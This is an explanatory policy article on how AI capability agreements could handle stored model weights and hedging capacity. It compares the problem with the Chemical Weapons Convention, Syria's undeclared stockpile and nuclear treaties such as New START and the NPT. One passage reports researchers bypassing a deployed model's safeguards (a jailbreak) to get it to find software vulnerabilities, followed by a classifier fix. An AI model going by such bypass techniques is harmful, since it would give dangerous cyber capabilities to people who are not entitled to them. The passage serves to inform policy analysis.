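# Stored AI models and hedging capacity in agreements to limit AI capabilities

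## What are dormant stockpiles and hedging capacity in AI?

In artificial intelligence, a dormant stockpile is a collection of trained AI models that an owner keeps but does not use. Hedging capacity is whatever a government or company keeps in reserve so that it could later acquire a capability it has agreed to do without. Both are problems for any agreement to limit AI capabilities. A trained model consists of computer files, so its owner can shut it down within hours, store the files on a few disks and run it again months later. A party could therefore comply with an agreement while keeping the means to break it later. Negotiators have dealt with a similar problem in chemical and nuclear weapons, although these are much harder to copy than AI models.

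### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, an American AI developer, to take its two newest models out of service, but they were back in service nineteen days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report.

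On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department, which administers most US export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

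The government lifted the ban in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

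The order applied only to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff were free to keep using the models in the meantime. Anthropic did not say whether they did. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and found that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old safeguards and the new ones. This work would have been hard to do without running Fable 5 somewhere, so some internal use probably continued.

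Nobody ordered Anthropic to delete the model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, examined the Commerce letter after Bloomberg published it. The letter restricted "sending or taking" the model outside the United States and releasing it to foreign nationals. Keeping it on a server in the United States did not breach those restrictions. Anthropic made no statement about the files, but it almost certainly kept them, because Fable 5 was back a day after the controls ended and no company can retrain a model of that size in a day.

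### Weights, training and use

These files hold the model's weights, which Rozenshtein describes as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The weights and the model's architecture, which determines how the numbers combine, make up the entire working system.

Training is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, to avoid losing the whole run to a fault and to compare versions. Training usually has several stages, and some of Fable 5's safeguards came from training it to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that trains a model this way may well have a checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse.

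Inference means running the finished model to get outputs from it. A member of the public who used Fable 5 sent text over the internet and got text back, without having access to the weights. Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when customers or the public get access, and internal when the developer or a government runs the model for its own purposes.

In these terms, the Commerce Department stopped external deployment for nineteen days, narrowed internal deployment for fourteen, and did not restrict weights, checkpoints or training. From June 26 to June 30, approved institutions could use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained under restriction, although the two share an underlying model. Anyone drafting an agreement should notice that the government's rule applied to named products. A rule about weights would have had to treat the two alike or specify which safeguards justified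 treating them differently.

### Three promises

In an agreement to limit AI, parties can promise not to develop a system, not to deploy it or not to possess it. People often use words like "ban" or "pause" for all three, but these promises allow very different things.

Non-development is a promise not to train a model of a given kind, which the parties have to define. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention a cap on the number of operations used in training, or a ceiling on a model's score in a risk evaluation, and they warn that someone must still show that such a rule addresses the actual danger. Not every call to slow AI goes this far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A party that promises non-development may still keep, run and sell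 every model it finished before the agreement took effect, and it may buy chips, collect data and improve its training code. The promise therefore favours parties that finish a training run shortly before signing.

Non-deployment is a promise not to run or release a model, though the party may still train and keep it. Baker and colleagues give an example of a conditional version, in which new frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) must undergo tests of how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, the developer must address it before large-scale deployment. By design, such a rule keeps a finished and possibly dangerous model in storage while evaluators work.

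A non-deployment promise that bans only public release still lets the developer run the model for its own research, which may be the use that a rival fears most. Anthropic has reported signs that models are getting better at automated AI research at an accelerating rate, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If so, a model that is never released to customers could still help to build its successor. A serious non-deployment promise would have to cover internal use too, with an exception for safety testing that someone would have to police.

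Non-possession is a promise to hold no copy of the weights, whether running or stored. A party that makes this promise can still keep everything it needs to train the model again, and can still use a copy that someone else holds. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of the leading American models stay in the United States while people all over the world use them. A state could promise non-possession and rent the same capability from an ally, but the ally would set the terms. European officials found this in June, when their access depended on decisions in Washington.

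A party can also possess a model it didn't develop, by stealing the weights or downloading them after another developer has published them. A developer that trains a model and then deletes every copy no longer possesses it, but still knows how to train it.

Reddie observes that policymakers are moving from rules about artifacts, such as weights, toward rules about use, and he finds this understandable because the most strategically relevant risks come from use. This approach is reasonable for a government supervising companies under its own law, because it can stop use quickly. When Washington sent a letter, the models were off within hours. But a state has no such authority over a rival, so it has to plan for the rival using any model it possesses whenever it chooses.

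### What a party can hold in reserve

Model weights are the most obvious thing for a party to keep if it wants to stay close to a forbidden capability. It could also keep several other things, which differ in how much work would remain to reach that capability.

- Finished weights need only chips and the software to run them. The party has already paid for the training.
- Earlier checkpoints may be almost as good. A party could destroy the model that an agreement names and keep a copy saved shortly before training ended. Or it could keep a version without the refusals, which for some military purposes might be the better one.
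- Training data and code let a party repeat a run without repeating the experiments that led to it. The data can include answers collected from someone else's model, since developers can train a new model on a stronger one's outputs, a practice called distillation.
- Idle chips can train a new model or run an old one. Baker and colleagues separate two cases that inspectors would have to rule out: unaccounted use of data centres that everyone knows about, and data centres or scattered collections of chips that nobody has declared.
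- Trained staff know which methods failed as well as which ones worked. They can also change tasks quickly. In the month before Fable 5's launch Anthropic moved people from various teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and nothing about that manoeuvre is peculiar to safeguards.

These reserves matter mostly in combination, because a party needs chips to run stored weights, and one that has only chips would have to do a full training run first. Non-possession, if everyone kept to it, would remove the finished weights and the checkpoints but leave the other reserves. An agreement can't remove what the staff know, and it would be more likely to monitor chips than to ban them because they have so many lawful uses. An agreement can therefore delay a party from regaining a capability, but it would struggle to prevent it.

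### Unreleased models at the leading developers

This matters mainly because developers do not release every model they train. Anthropic has documented its own case in some detail.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) presents as the company's most capable model to that date. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the general public. By late May, it was reporting "swift progress" on safeguards and planning a wide release of models with similar abilities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It released Fable 5 on June 9. For about two months, then, the public could not use the strongest model Anthropic had described.

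In a risk report published on August 14, Anthropic disclosed two internal models. It described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, but Axios reported that the company's staff rely on it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work, so it is not dormant. Model 1, which is roughly as capable as Mythos 5, is closer to a stored model because Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, but did not say how many.

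Evidence from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is thinner. On July 21 the company disclosed an unreleased internal research prototype, as the law firm Spencer Fane noted, but that alone does not show that the prototype was stronger than OpenAI's public models. GPT-5.6 is a clearer example. On June 26 OpenAI had the model ready for an open launch but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. The wider launch was approved around July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

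All of this information comes from the companies themselves, and they publish it late. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the company publishes such reports only every three to six months (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The Trump administration, meanwhile, has not published its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the unknowns. The disclosures are good evidence that one leading company has stronger unreleased models, but they are not enough to estimate how many exist across the industry, and they do not cover models that governments may hold.

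### Latency and hedging

The terms "latency" and "hedging" are borrowed from the study of states that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Latency is the ability to acquire a forbidden capability quickly, whatever the owner intends. Hedging is the policy of deliberately keeping or building latency in order to have the option later. Every company that has trained a frontier model has latency because it has the people, the code and the files. It is also hedging if it keeps them in order to preserve that option.

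The recent cases show that it is hard to tell from a shelved model alone why it was shelved. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos as a precaution until it had better safeguards. It describes Model 2 as a product of ordinary research and development, one experimental version among many. No treaty limiting AI capabilities bound the company, so neither model was a hedge against one. If such a treaty had been in force, a government that wanted to keep Model 2 ready in case the treaty collapsed would have stored the same weights in the same way, and could have given either of Anthropic's explanations, perhaps sincerely.

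To judge why an owner keeps a model, an inspector would have to look beyond the files to the owner's chips, drills and custody arrangements. An owner that keeps a model only for safety research has little need for enough idle chips to serve it to millions of users, or for regular drills in bringing it back into service. It should also be fairly willing to hand the weights to a joint custodian. An owner that resists all such arrangements invites suspicion, though it may only be worried about theft. None of these clues is conclusive, and motives can change without leaving a physical trace. For example, a model that a laboratory shelved as unsafe becomes a hedge once its government decides to keep it as one.

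An agreement would also make stored models more valuable. The Center for American Progress notes that "frontier" is a moving benchmark. While developers are competing, a model that sits unused for a year falls behind, so they gain little from hoarding it. Once an agreement halts development, stored models become outdated more slowly or not at all. Models that the parties had in storage when they signed could stay at or near the frontier for as long as the agreement lasted.

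## How have treaties dealt with weapons that already existed?

Past treaties have dealt with stored weapons in two main ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its parties to declare all their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons limited the warheads that the United States and Russia kept on missiles and bombers, but mostly did not cover those in storage.

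### Declaring and sealing the stockpile

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, so it combines non-development with non-possession. It came into force on April 29, 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections.

Article III of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires a state to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. An annex, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, lists what the declaration must contain: the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site, a diagram showing the bunkers, and an inventory that includes the calibre of each munition and the weight of its chemical fill. The state must also report any transfer since 1946 of more than a tonne of a chemical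 in a year. These reports can be cross-checked, because one country's export should appear as another's import.

By the time it declares its weapons, the state must also stop moving them out of storage, except to destroy them. It may keep maintaining them, since old munitions can be dangerous, but it may not replace the agent or modify the munitions. Otherwise, it could improve its stock while waiting to destroy it.

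Inspectors then visit the sites and compare the stock with the declaration. The annex gives them unimpeded access to every part of a storage facility and lets them choose which items to examine. They attach seals that show whether anyone has removed stock, and tags that reveal tampering. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of later visits and chooses the sites so that the state can't predict when inspectors will visit a particular site.

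The stated purpose of the first inspection is to confirm that a state's declaration is accurate. A rival also wants to know that the declaration is complete. Inspectors at a declared bunker can confirm that it holds what the state reported, but not that there are no undeclared bunkers. To address this problem, the Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection at short notice (Green, Moulton and Parthemore, 2023, *Fulfilling the Humane Promise of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). No party requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

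Destruction is the last step. The annex defines it as an "essentially irreversible" conversion of the chemicals into a form unsuitable for weapons, and it bans dumping them in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. Inspectors stay at the destruction plant while it is operating. They get at least four hours' notice before a shipment leaves storage, check what arrives, watch the process, and examine both the end product and the mutilated metal casings. The OPCW confirms that a given quantity has been destroyed only after these checks.

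### Why the Convention staged destruction

The annex divides weapons into categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on chemicals in the Convention's Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, which includes sarin and mustard agent. These weapons had the following timetable.

| Years after entry into force | Deadline for the original parties | Minimum share of Category 1 weapons destroyed |
|---|---|---|
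| 3 | April 2000 | 1% |
| 5 | April 2002 | 20% |
| 7 | April 2004 | 45% |
| 10 | April 2007 | 100% |

Less dangerous chemical weapons (Category 2) and unfilled munitions (Category 3) had to go within five years, in equal annual steps.

The drafters wanted to prevent any party from gaining an advantage partway through destruction. The annex refers to the parties' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period" and bases the order of destruction on a principle of "levelling out". Equal percentage cuts bring the stockpiles closer in size because the larger one loses more tonnes. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes. The United States had about 27,800, judging from the percentages in the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022). If both countries had destroyed 45% on time, Russia's lead would have shrunk from about 12,200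 tonnes to about 6,700. The ratio would have stayed the same, so a party that withdrew at that point would have been no stronger relative to the other than when it started.

The first stage was tiny so that the parties could test their destruction plants and see how the inspections worked before either had given up much.

The United States and Russia did not destroy their chemical weapons at the same pace. Congress ordered the destruction of the US stockpile in 1986, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the work began in 1990. Russia was short of money and did not start until 2000, the year by which it should have destroyed its first 1%. The United States then fell behind too. By March 2004, a month before the deadline for destroying 45% of its stockpile, it had destroyed 27.6% (Nayan 2023, *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*). It did not reach 45% until 2007.

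Neither country used the other's delays as a reason to stop destroying its weapons. Staging doesn't deserve much of the credit for this, because the timetable never had to restrain a country determined to keep its stockpile. By the 1990s neither army seems to have wanted these weapons very much. The Pentagon's announcement of the end of the programme, *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*, calls the stockpile "obsolete".

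### Sixteen years late

No country with declared chemical weapons finished destroying them by the April 2007 deadline. Albania was the first to finish, in July of that year. South Korea, which asked the OPCW not to identify it, finished in 2008, and India finished in 2009. Libya and Iraq joined the Convention later and finished in early 2018.

The United States asked for an extension to April 2012. Its ambassador, Eric Javits, said he requested that date because it was the latest the treaty allowed, and that his government did not expect to meet it. The annex rules out any extension beyond 15 years, so after April 2012 the two largest possessors, the United States and Russia, were both in breach of it. The other parties accepted later dates instead of treating this as a violation. This was probably wise, because both countries were destroying weapons under inspection and nobody had a faster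 method. But Russia and Iran used the missed deadlines to question whether the United States was serious about the Convention.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, with foreign money and technical help. The United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky on July 7, 2023. This completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, 72,304.34 tonnes in total (OPCW, 2023). India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, NACWC, divides the total into 70,493 tonnes of Category 1 weapons and 1,811 tonnes of Category 2.

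The US programme took 33 years. The Arms Control Association's history of it shows that the Army knew how to burn nerve agent from the start, and its first incinerator opened in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Much of the later delay came from trying to burn the agent near people's homes. The Army originally planned three central incinerators, but moving the weapons across the country was so contentious that in 1988 it switched to eight plants, one at each mainland storage site. Congress later banned the transport. Every incinerator then needed its own hearings and environmental reports.

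Local opposition to incineration was strong and had some basis. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency fined the Army for releasing nerve agent from a stack. Greenpeace, the Sierra Club, Native American communities and residents' groups campaigned against incineration, and some of them sued. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the Army to look into other methods. The Army used chemical neutralisation at its last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky. The head of the citizens' commission at Blue Grass, the Kentucky site, said the main challenge was persuading the military to give up incineration, which it had chosen without public input (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Colorado did not start destroying weapons until 2015, and Kentucky did not start until 2019, twelve years after the original deadline for finishing.

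Congress's auditors also blamed operational accidents, poor emergency preparedness, unfunded requirements and the Army's management of the programme. Safety came first by policy, and a senior Army official told Congress in 1991 that the schedule would "not be a primary driver". The Arms Control Association puts the programme's cost since 1986 at more than $41.7 billion, adjusted for inflation, or about $1.5 million per tonne.

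### What parties may keep

The Convention's Verification Annex still lets each state hold up to one tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Armies need samples to test masks, detectors and antidotes, and some of the chemicals have medical uses. The state may make them at one small declared facility, which inspectors visit. Other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare that production.

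The Arms Control Association notes that as little as 100 milligrams of sarin can kill, so the one-tonne allowance theoretically amounts to ten million lethal doses. A terrorist could cause great harm with a small part of that. An army would need far more, because most of the agent in a chemical attack never reaches anyone. The US stockpile was almost 28,000 times as large as the allowance. The drafters could set a fairly generous limit because the military value of nerve agent depends on how much of it a state has.

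Treaties have also dealt with the capacity to make more weapons. According to the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the Chemical Weapons Convention required states to declare every production plant, including its building number and the names of the companies that had run it since 1946. Fourteen states declared 97 plants, although only eight declared stockpiles. The fourteen states destroyed 74 plants and converted the other 23 to peaceful work. Converted plants may not handle Schedule 1 chemicals and remain subject to inspection under Article V of the Convention.

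Conversion is a useful precedent for AI data centres because governments are unlikely to demolish them. The owner keeps the building and most of its economic value, while inspectors check that it is not used for forbidden work. But a chemical plant's pipes and vessels suit some products better than others, and inspectors can take samples from them. AI chips can switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one on the same day.

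### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. These left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants Syria had declared. Under the Convention's procedures, the declared programme no longer existed, but in 2017 the Syrian government attacked civilians in Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

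Since 2014, OPCW staff have raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration, many of them about chemicals and munitions that they could not account for. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they had resolved only seven by May 2026, and concludes that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". The other parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but neither the suspension nor the staff's questions uncovered the missing weapons.

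After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites to OPCW inspectors, gave them access to former weapons experts and handed over boxes of documents. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others that might have played a part in the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some were of the type used at Ghouta. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, a Syrian human rights campaigner, counts more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin, and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's language is more careful, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation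 for so many undeclared weapons.

Since then the work has gone faster. In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on reinstating Syria's rights (Libnanews, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. By early September Syria had also found another production plant and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). On November 23 a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

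Even with a cooperative government, no one can say when the search will end. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doesn't believe the country will ever manage "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

There are similar doubts about Russia. It destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but its operatives used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in Russia, in Britain in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Green and colleagues question whether Russia's declaration was complete because of these attacks. The attacks show that Russia kept at least a small supply and the knowledge to make it, but they required so little Novichok that they don't prove Russia hid a military stockpile.

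### Stored warheads and upload

The strategic arms treaties between the United States and Russia concentrated on missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites can count, and did not require either country to destroy its warheads. Warheads are harder to verify, because one fits in the back of a truck and close inspection could reveal how it works. Both governments also wanted spare warheads in case one type developed a fault or the other country broke the treaty.

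New START, the last of these treaties, came into force in February 2011. Article II allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty silos. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or require either side to declare how many it had.

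This left both countries with upload capacity, the ability to return stored warheads to missiles that have room for them. Each American Minuteman III missile currently carries one warhead, but some can carry three. Trident submarine missiles also have room for more. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 1,930 warheads in reserve, which the treaty did not count, compared with about 1,770 deployed.

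Crews can load bombers with stored weapons fairly quickly, but for missiles they have to bring warheads out of storage, open each missile and fit them, one missile at a time. Refitting all the submarines and silos would take a long time, and some of the work would be visible. New START worked tolerably well without counting stored warheads partly for this reason, and partly because both sides had a reserve. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had nevertheless already recognized that leaving stored warheads unregulated was a problem. At Helsinki in March 1997, they agreed that their countries' next treaty should make warhead stocks more transparent and provide for destroying warheads, to prevent a rapid increase in their number. Their governments never concluded that treaty.

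When New START expired on February 5, 2026, the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein (2026) in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. Six months later, no talks were under way, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said at the end of September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday". *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026)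 reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is far short of agreeing on a numerical limit.

Stored warheads became part of the dispute over the treaty's end. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant upload, for which the usual Russian term means "return potential". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia also stores warheads, so his account of who is to blame deserves little weight. But his complaint illustrates how a reserve that both sides tolerated under a treaty can look like a threat once the treaty has ended.

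### What carries over to model weights

Anyone with the right password can delete a model's files in minutes. Deletion involves none of the incinerators, permits and lawsuits that took up so much of the US programme, so the parties to an AI agreement could all delete their copies on the same day. None of them would have to spend ten years partly disarmed while facing a rival. They would still need a way to prove that every copy had been deleted, which is a hard problem.

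The Convention's percentages would make no sense for weights, because a developer that has deleted 99 of its 100 copies of a model can recreate them from the last one. A country that has destroyed 45% of its nerve agent, by contrast, has lost close to 45% of its ability to use it. If the parties wanted to build confidence in stages, they could delete one model at a time, starting with older ones and ending with the strongest.

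The research allowance has the same flaw. One tonne of nerve agent is tolerable because an army can't do much with it, but a single copy of a model kept for safety research preserves the whole capability. An allowance for weights would have to restrict who could access the copy and how many chips they could run it on. The smallpox virus is a closer precedent than nerve agent because it can also multiply from a tiny sample.

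The freeze on weapons in storage would be easier to adapt. The Convention forbids a party to replace the agent in a munition that is awaiting destruction, and an AI agreement could forbid further training of a stored model. Inspectors could check this easily. When the model is declared, they would record a cryptographic hash of its files, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files at all. They could use the hash, like a seal on a bunker, to check the copy in front of them but not to learn about copies elsewhere.

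An agreement could also follow New START by limiting the models in use and leaving stored ones alone. That would be simpler to negotiate, but it would lose much of what made upload (returning stored warheads to missiles) tolerable. Technicians take a long time to refit missiles, and they do it at places the other side watches. By contrast, Anthropic had Fable 5 back in service the day after the US government lifted its controls. If a rival could do the same with a better model in storage, a limit on deployed models would give very little warning.

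Parties to an AI agreement would also be giving up something they valued more. American and Russian generals could give up their nerve agent because they had little use for it, whereas a frontier model is one of the most valuable things its owner has. The parties would be much more tempted to keep a copy than states were to keep nerve agent in 1997, so the chemical record is weaker evidence about AI than it looks.

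The main difficulty with stored models is therefore finding every copy rather than destroying them. The OPCW knew for twelve years that something was wrong with Syria's declaration, and the missing items were bombs and rockets. A copy of a model's weights could be on a few disks in a safe. Chemical weapons also leave traces. In 2025 and 2026, inspectors found chemical warfare agents in samples from decaying barrels buried in Syria. A disk in storage leaves no residue and uses no power.

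Some copies would be missing because of honest mistakes. A developer that serves a model to the public may have its weights on thousands of machines in several countries, with backups that nobody remembers. Munitions from the world wars still turn up in farmers' fields, and the Convention has separate rules for such old weapons. An AI agreement would need something similar for forgotten backups, because an engineer who found one would have a good reason to keep quiet if reporting it exposed the company to a charge of cheating.

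The most useful precedent from Syria may be the use of documents and interviews. Training a frontier model takes many people and leaves evidence such as electricity bills, chip purchases, computer logs and internal messages. Inspectors could use this evidence to work out which models a developer had trained and who had received copies, then ask about any that were absent from its declaration. This would work well for finding a model that a party had left out entirely, but much less well for finding an extra copy of a model that the party had declared and deleted in front of witnesses, because a single engineer could have made that copy and told nobody.

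## How do nuclear agreements treat states that could build a bomb but have not?

Nuclear agreements generally let states come close to building a bomb, as long as they declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its parties from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, but not from making the material used in them. When governments have worried about a particular state, they have tried to lengthen the time it would need to build a weapon. Their most elaborate attempt was the 2015 deal with Iran.

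### Why the treaty permits enrichment

A nuclear bomb has a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a civilian nuclear industry can produce either. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5% and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, but the same centrifuges can make both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb.

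Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are the accounting rules and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, but many governments read it as allowing both. Alvin Chew's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (RSIS, 2026) takes the same view of enrichment.

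The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knowingly allowed states to remain capable of building a bomb. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) explains that many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an emergency. The treaty therefore lets a party withdraw at three months' notice on national security grounds, and it never defines what it means to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon.

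This bargain relied on two assumptions that have since weakened. Negotiators expected enrichment to be difficult and hard to hide, but a state can build and run a centrifuge plant far more secretly than they imagined. They also expected that states without nuclear weapons would mostly not stockpile near-weapons-grade material on a false pretext, but Iran later did so, with no plausible civilian use for it.

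For decades, NPT members that cheated did so in secret plants with little connection to their declared ones. Soon after the 2015 deal, Carlson warned in *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* of "safeguarded proliferation", in which a state builds its capability openly, under inspection, and uses it to make weapons when it chooses. Levite and Dalton add that inspectors can unintentionally help such a state. Each time they confirm that its growing stock matches its declaration, the state can present the stock as legitimate.

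A state can lose permission to enrich uranium. UN Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, but Iran kept enriching for most of the years they applied.

### Latency and hedging

Scholars measure latency in different ways. The political scientist Scott Sagan treated it as the time a state would need to build a weapon from its current level of technology. Rachel Whitlark and Rupal Mehta look at whether a state can enrich or reprocess, which is easier to observe but gives little idea of the time involved. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted 32 countries that had built an enrichment or reprocessing plant by 2012, including small laboratory plants and some that had closed. The current list is shorter. Apart from the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises, RSIS names Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that enrich uranium. Iran also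 did until June 2025.

In 2002 Ariel Levite defined hedging as a strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, the option of acquiring nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years. Vipin Narang later divided hedgers into three groups by how far they had gone and what they were waiting for. Technical hedgers have the civilian technology but no clear plan to use it for weapons. Insurance hedgers would build a bomb if their security worsened, for example if an ally withdrew its protection. Japan is the usual example. Hard hedgers, such as Sweden before it joined the NPT, have done much of the weapons work and are waiting for a political decision. These labels depend partly on what leaders intend, so an inspector who only counted centrifuges could put a state in the wrong group.

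In their 2026 paper, Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capability that a state builds up without wanting a weapons option. The usual meaning is broader and doesn't depend on the state's intentions. They focus mainly on an advanced form of hedging that they call the nuclear threshold. A state has reached it if it could have at least one nuclear explosive device roughly three to six months after deciding to build one.

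In one view, a state that has made a bomb's core and other components has passed the threshold, even if nobody has assembled them. India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, only hours or days from a usable bomb. Pakistan reportedly kept its cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart.

Few states have stayed close to a nuclear weapon for long. About thirty explored building one between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most of those that came close stopped short or reversed course. Levite and Dalton attribute some of these reversals to American security guarantees, cost and domestic opposition, though they admit that nobody can prove which mattered most.

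### What breakout time measures

Analysts measure breakout time from a government's decision to break its limits, usually until the state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. RSIS puts this amount at 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% purity, and estimates breakout time from the state's declared stock and the capacity of its enrichment plants. RSIS describes breakout time as an IAEA measure, but the best-known estimates have come from governments and independent analysts.

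A state that has enriched enough uranium for a bomb still has to turn it from gas into metal, shape the core and build a warhead around it. To use the weapon, it also needs a missile or aircraft to carry the warhead and forces trained to handle it. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in less than two weeks but would need several more months to produce a weapon.

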